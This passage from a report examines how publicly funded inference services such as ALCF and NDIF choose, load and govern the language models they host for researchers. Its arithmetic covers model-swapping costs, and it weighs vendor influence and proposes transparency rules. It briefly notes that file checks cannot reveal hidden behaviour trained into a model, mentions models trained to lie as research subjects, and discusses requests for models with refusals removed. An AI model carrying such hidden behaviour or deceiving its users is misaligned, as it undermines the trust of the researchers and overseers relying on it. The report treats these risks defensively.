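A model with safe weights can still come with unsafe code. A developer who invents a new architecture often publishes Python files for running it, and Hugging Face's library will execute them if the user turns on an option to trust them. Staff can read the code, wait until a standard library supports the architecture, or run the model in a container that has no internet connection and can't reach other users' files. ALCF lets its machines run only functions that administrators have registered in advance. According to Tanikanti and colleagues, this prevents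 malicious code from running. It is a good defence against code that a user sends with a request, but a registered function that loads a model could still open a harmful file, so the operator also needs to check the model's files.

These checks also can't reveal hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model.

Then the operator has to find out whether its software can run the model. SambaNova, which makes AI chips, instructs users in *Deploy custom checkpoints* to match each checkpoint with a configuration for the same architecture. The software doesn't verify the match, and a wrong one causes errors when the model runs. Trying a small model from the same family first can reveal such problems before anyone moves 840 GB of weights. On NDIF, staff would also have to confirm that NNsight can reach the parts of the model the student wants to change.

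NDIF might then have to unload another large model to load hers. On Sophia, where each node has eight 40 GB GPUs, the weights alone would take up three nodes. ALCF estimates that the first query to an inactive model may take 10 to 15 minutes, plus any time in the queue. Its website shows whether each model is live, starting, queued or offline.

ALCF keeps a requested model loaded for up to 24 hours, but removes it sooner if it goes unused for two hours. These limits are reasonable for a service that answers questions, but awkward for interpretability research. If the student collected activations in the morning and spent three hours analysing them, she would have to load the model again before her next experiment. Users who need longer sessions or a reservation can contact ALCF staff.

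Unloading the model frees the GPUs, and the operator can leave the weights on disk in case she comes back. It should also give her a record of exactly what ran:

- the model's name and the version number of its files on Hugging Face;
- a checksum, which is a short code calculated from a file that will almost certainly change if anything in the file does;
- the precision, the software versions and the type of GPU;
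- the times at which the model was loaded and unloaded.

With this record and the experiment file that NNsight saves, another group could load the same weights and repeat her work. They couldn't do this if her model was a private checkpoint that the university later deleted, so anyone who publishes results from a modified model should deposit its weights somewhere permanent, if the weights are safe to share.

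### How much time swapping wastes

While a node is loading a model, nobody can run experiments on it. If loading takes L minutes and people then use the model for S minutes, the share of time lost is

L / (L + S)

In an illustrative case where a model takes 15 minutes to load, the slow end of ALCF's estimate, loading takes up 25 per cent of the node's time if people then use the model for 45 minutes, and 5 per cent if they use it for 285 minutes. To keep the loss at 5 per cent, people have to use a model for 19 times as long as it takes to load.

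The operator can reduce the time lost to loading by grouping requests for the same model and running them one after another. If the model takes L minutes to load and k researchers each need it for S minutes, it loads only once, and the share of time lost falls to L / (L + kS).

| Requests per loading | Minutes of use | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 90 | 14.3% |
| 4 | 180 | 7.7% |
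| 6 | 270 | 5.3% |
| 12 | 540 | 2.7% |

Waiting for more requests delays the earliest ones. If someone asks for a particular model every two hours, an operator that waits for six requests makes the first person wait ten hours. That would hardly matter to a researcher with a finished list of experiments, but it would frustrate one who needed each result to plan the next experiment.

Large jobs from one person work just as well. ALCF accepts files of up to 150,000 requests, and an example job in its guide processed 100,000 in about seven hours and 44 minutes. If the node spent another 15 minutes loading the model, loading would take up only 3 per cent of the total time. Tanikanti and colleagues reported that the service had run 4.6 million requests in 49 such batches, or about 94,000 per batch.

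The basic formula leaves out some wasted time. If the operator has to unload a permanent model to fit the student's and reload it afterwards, a 45-minute session wastes 40 per cent of the node's time instead of 25. A long idle limit can waste more time than loading does. If her model sat unused for two hours after those 45 minutes while someone else was waiting for the node, the loss would be 75 per cent, not counting the reload. An operator could avoid most of this waste by keeping an unused model in memory only until another request needs the space.

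Idle hardware is therefore a serious objection to letting everyone load models for short sessions, but a weak one if sessions are long or the operator groups them. Reserving only some of the nodes for requested models also limits the lost time. If half of a service's nodes are open to requests and those nodes lose 25 per cent of their time, the whole service loses 12.5 per cent. NDIF has only one large node, so it would have to reserve time instead of machines, for example two days a week for models that researchers request.

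### Does the researcher know best?

A researcher usually knows better than an operator which model she needs for her study. Staff who see a request for an old base model may not realise that she wants to compare it with another model. Heithoff and colleagues come close to making this argument, though they don't propose that researchers should have the final decision. Participants in their eDIF pilot wanted to switch between models mid-session so they could compare results quickly. The team now hopes to host smaller European models that are otherwise hard to access, such as Teuken from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes.

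Letting researchers choose their own models could scatter the results. If twenty groups choose twenty different models, each may publish a finding that nobody else checks. This objection doesn't appear in any of the works discussed so far, but it follows from the value of shared test subjects like GPT-2 small, and it is a good reason to keep a core list. An operator could also ask anyone who requests an unusual model to run one basic experiment on a core model as well, so that other groups have a result to compare with theirs. Some scattering is useful, since the limits of the steering methods became clear only after tests on many more models.

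### Vendors and heavy users

Public money arguably shouldn't direct researchers' attention towards particular companies. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) makes a related argument for hosts that have no incentive to compete with the companies whose models they run. David Bau, whose laboratory is behind NDIF, was thinking mainly of businesses that build on someone else's model and don't want to reveal their data to its developer. He also envisaged several linked providers that share an interface, which would make it easier for researchers to switch between them. His argument is about who runs the service, and applying it to the choice of models is this report's inference.

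ALCF's list shows why the extension makes sense. All eight chat models that it kept permanently loaded on Sophia in June 2026 came from Meta, OpenAI or Google. ALCF describes the permanent models as popular, and there is no sign that it favours those companies. But users can query a permanent model at once and may have to wait 15 minutes for another one, so keeping a model loaded attracts use. Tanikanti and colleagues write that the catalogue reflects user demand and patterns of use. An operator that judges popularity by use may be measuring the effect of its own earlier choices.

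Letting researchers choose could replace vendors' influence with that of the heaviest users. In the ten months that Tanikanti and colleagues describe, 76 people used the service, and the 49 batches they submitted accounted for more than half of all requests and about 60 per cent of the generated text. At most 49 people submitted those batches, and possibly only a few did. If staff ranked models by how much text each one generated, these users' choices would outweigh everyone else's. On-demand loading has a similar weakness, since one large group could keep the queue full of its own models.

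Quotas would do much to keep heavy users from dominating the choice of models. Heithoff and colleagues are considering reserved time slots and a limit on each user's GPU time. A limit per research group would be harder to evade, because a large laboratory can open many accounts. The operator could also rank models by the number of separate projects that need them, so that a very large job would count only once.

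### Checkpoints, modified models and misuse

A list based on popularity will rarely include a training checkpoint or a model deliberately trained to lie. Nobody cited so far uses this to argue for researcher choice, but NDIF's offer of on-demand checkpoints suggests that it sees the need.

Such models do sometimes reach an operator's list. ALCF hosts four versions of AuroraGPT, a model Argonne developed, and their names refer to different kinds of later training. A researcher could use them to compare how each method changed the model's answers. ALCF probably hosts them because Argonne made them, though. An outside student with four versions of her own model would have to persuade the staff to host them or use a launch tool like the Swiss one.

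Modified models also carry the greatest security risk. Thousands of people have used a famous model's files, so somebody would probably have noticed any harmful code in them. A checkpoint from an unknown account has had no such scrutiny. Restricting requests to safetensors files and architectures that the software already supports would remove most of the danger, and isolation would contain much of the rest.

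Misuse is harder to prevent with technical checks. Someone could ask a university to load a version of a powerful model whose refusals had been removed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that tools like theirs could help people exploit a model's weaknesses, and they call for monitoring. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to limit what people could ask of certain models or change in them, and to require applications only for the riskiest models. The application rule would suit on-demand loading well. A small model that anyone can run on a laptop adds almost no risk and could load automatically, while a very capable one without safeguards should wait for a person to review the project. Solaiman and colleagues note that a host can limit a user's requests or block the user, so a mistaken approval doesn't have to be permanent.

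### New models and the people who make them work

Researchers who choose their own models might also study new ones sooner. Kembery and colleagues warn that poor decisions about access could delay safety research. They argue that now may be a critical time to study models if today's are fairly safe and later ones are not. They were writing about access that AI companies control, but a university that takes months to add a model to its approved list causes the same delay.

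The time saved by letting researchers choose models depends on the operator. Salim (2026) told users in *ALCF Inference Service* that the centre was continually adding newly released models. If staff already do this promptly, a request system would save little time for well-known models and more for obscure ones.

New models are also the most likely to need engineering work before they will run. Heithoff and colleagues consider setting up models by trial and error, as they did in the eDIF pilot, manageable for a few models but inefficient for many. A promise to load "any compatible model" can therefore exclude the designs that researchers most want to examine. Extending the promise to incompatible models would commit engineers to work that might serve only one project.

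One solution is to let researchers adapt the software to new architectures and contribute the code, which staff would only have to review. This would favour groups with good programmers, so the operator should also keep some engineering time for requests from smaller groups. Giving students credits to rent bare GPUs doesn't solve the problem, because they would have to do the engineering themselves.

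### Rules that would make a choice accountable

Kembery and colleagues want AI companies to publish their criteria for granting, refusing and withdrawing access, and to be open about how they decide. There is no obvious reason why a publicly funded operator should explain less than a private company.

An operator should publish its criteria before anyone applies. These should cover the licence, the maximum size, the accepted file formats and architectures, and the risks that require a review. They should also include a rule for choosing between two acceptable models when there isn't enough memory for both, because staff have the most discretion there. "Scientific merit" is too vague on its own. A usable rule might give priority to the model that more projects need, then to the one that is harder to study elsewhere, and settle a tie at random. If software makes the decision, as in on-demand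 loading, it should show the researcher which check her model failed.

A public log of requests would show whether staff follow those criteria. Each entry could give the model, the date, the decision and the reason for it. The log would leave out users' prompts and code. The name of a model can still reveal what a group is working on, so researchers should be able to delay their entry until they publish. Unlike a list of hosted models, the log would also show which models people wanted and couldn't get.

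With such a log, researchers could learn why ALCF's catalogue changed. In 2025 it included four Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Tanikanti and colleagues. Salim's list from August 2026 has none and gives no reason. Staff may have removed them because they were old or little used, or because a government laboratory would rather not host Chinese models. The federal order against DeepSeek doesn't cover Qwen. A researcher deciding whether to build a project on another Chinese model would want to know which explanation was right.

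A researcher would also need notice before a model is removed. Clemson gives two weeks' notice for its long-term models, which is enough to finish an experiment that is nearly done, but not to run new tests that a journal's reviewers may request months later. An operator could promise to keep a core model available for a year and, like Clemson, offer each retired model on demand afterwards. It would need an exception for emergencies, such as malicious code in a model's files, and should explain any such removal afterwards.

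Operators should disclose their ties to vendors even when those ties have done no harm. An operator might receive free processors from one company, credits from another and research funding from a third. Hardware alone can limit which models an operator offers. ALCF's Metis machine uses SambaNova's chips and software, and in June 2026 it offered only two language models, compared with 24 on Sophia. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name the public and private funders of NDIF in their paper. An operator should publish the same information next to its list of models and keep staff with a financial interest in a developer out of decisions about its models. Under a credit scheme, the funder could publish how much of its money went to each provider.

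Finally, a researcher should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, and should get an answer within a couple of weeks. An appeal could correct a misread licence or an inflated estimate of memory, but it can't help if the machine is full. Kembery and colleagues also ask governments to consider how to help people who lose access to a model. For an academic, the most useful help might be a few more weeks with the old model, or credits to finish the work elsewhere.

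A service as small as eDIF, which students ran on one server, could write a page of criteria, keep a public spreadsheet of requests and find a professor from another department who agrees to hear complaints, but it couldn't support a formal committee and an appeals board.
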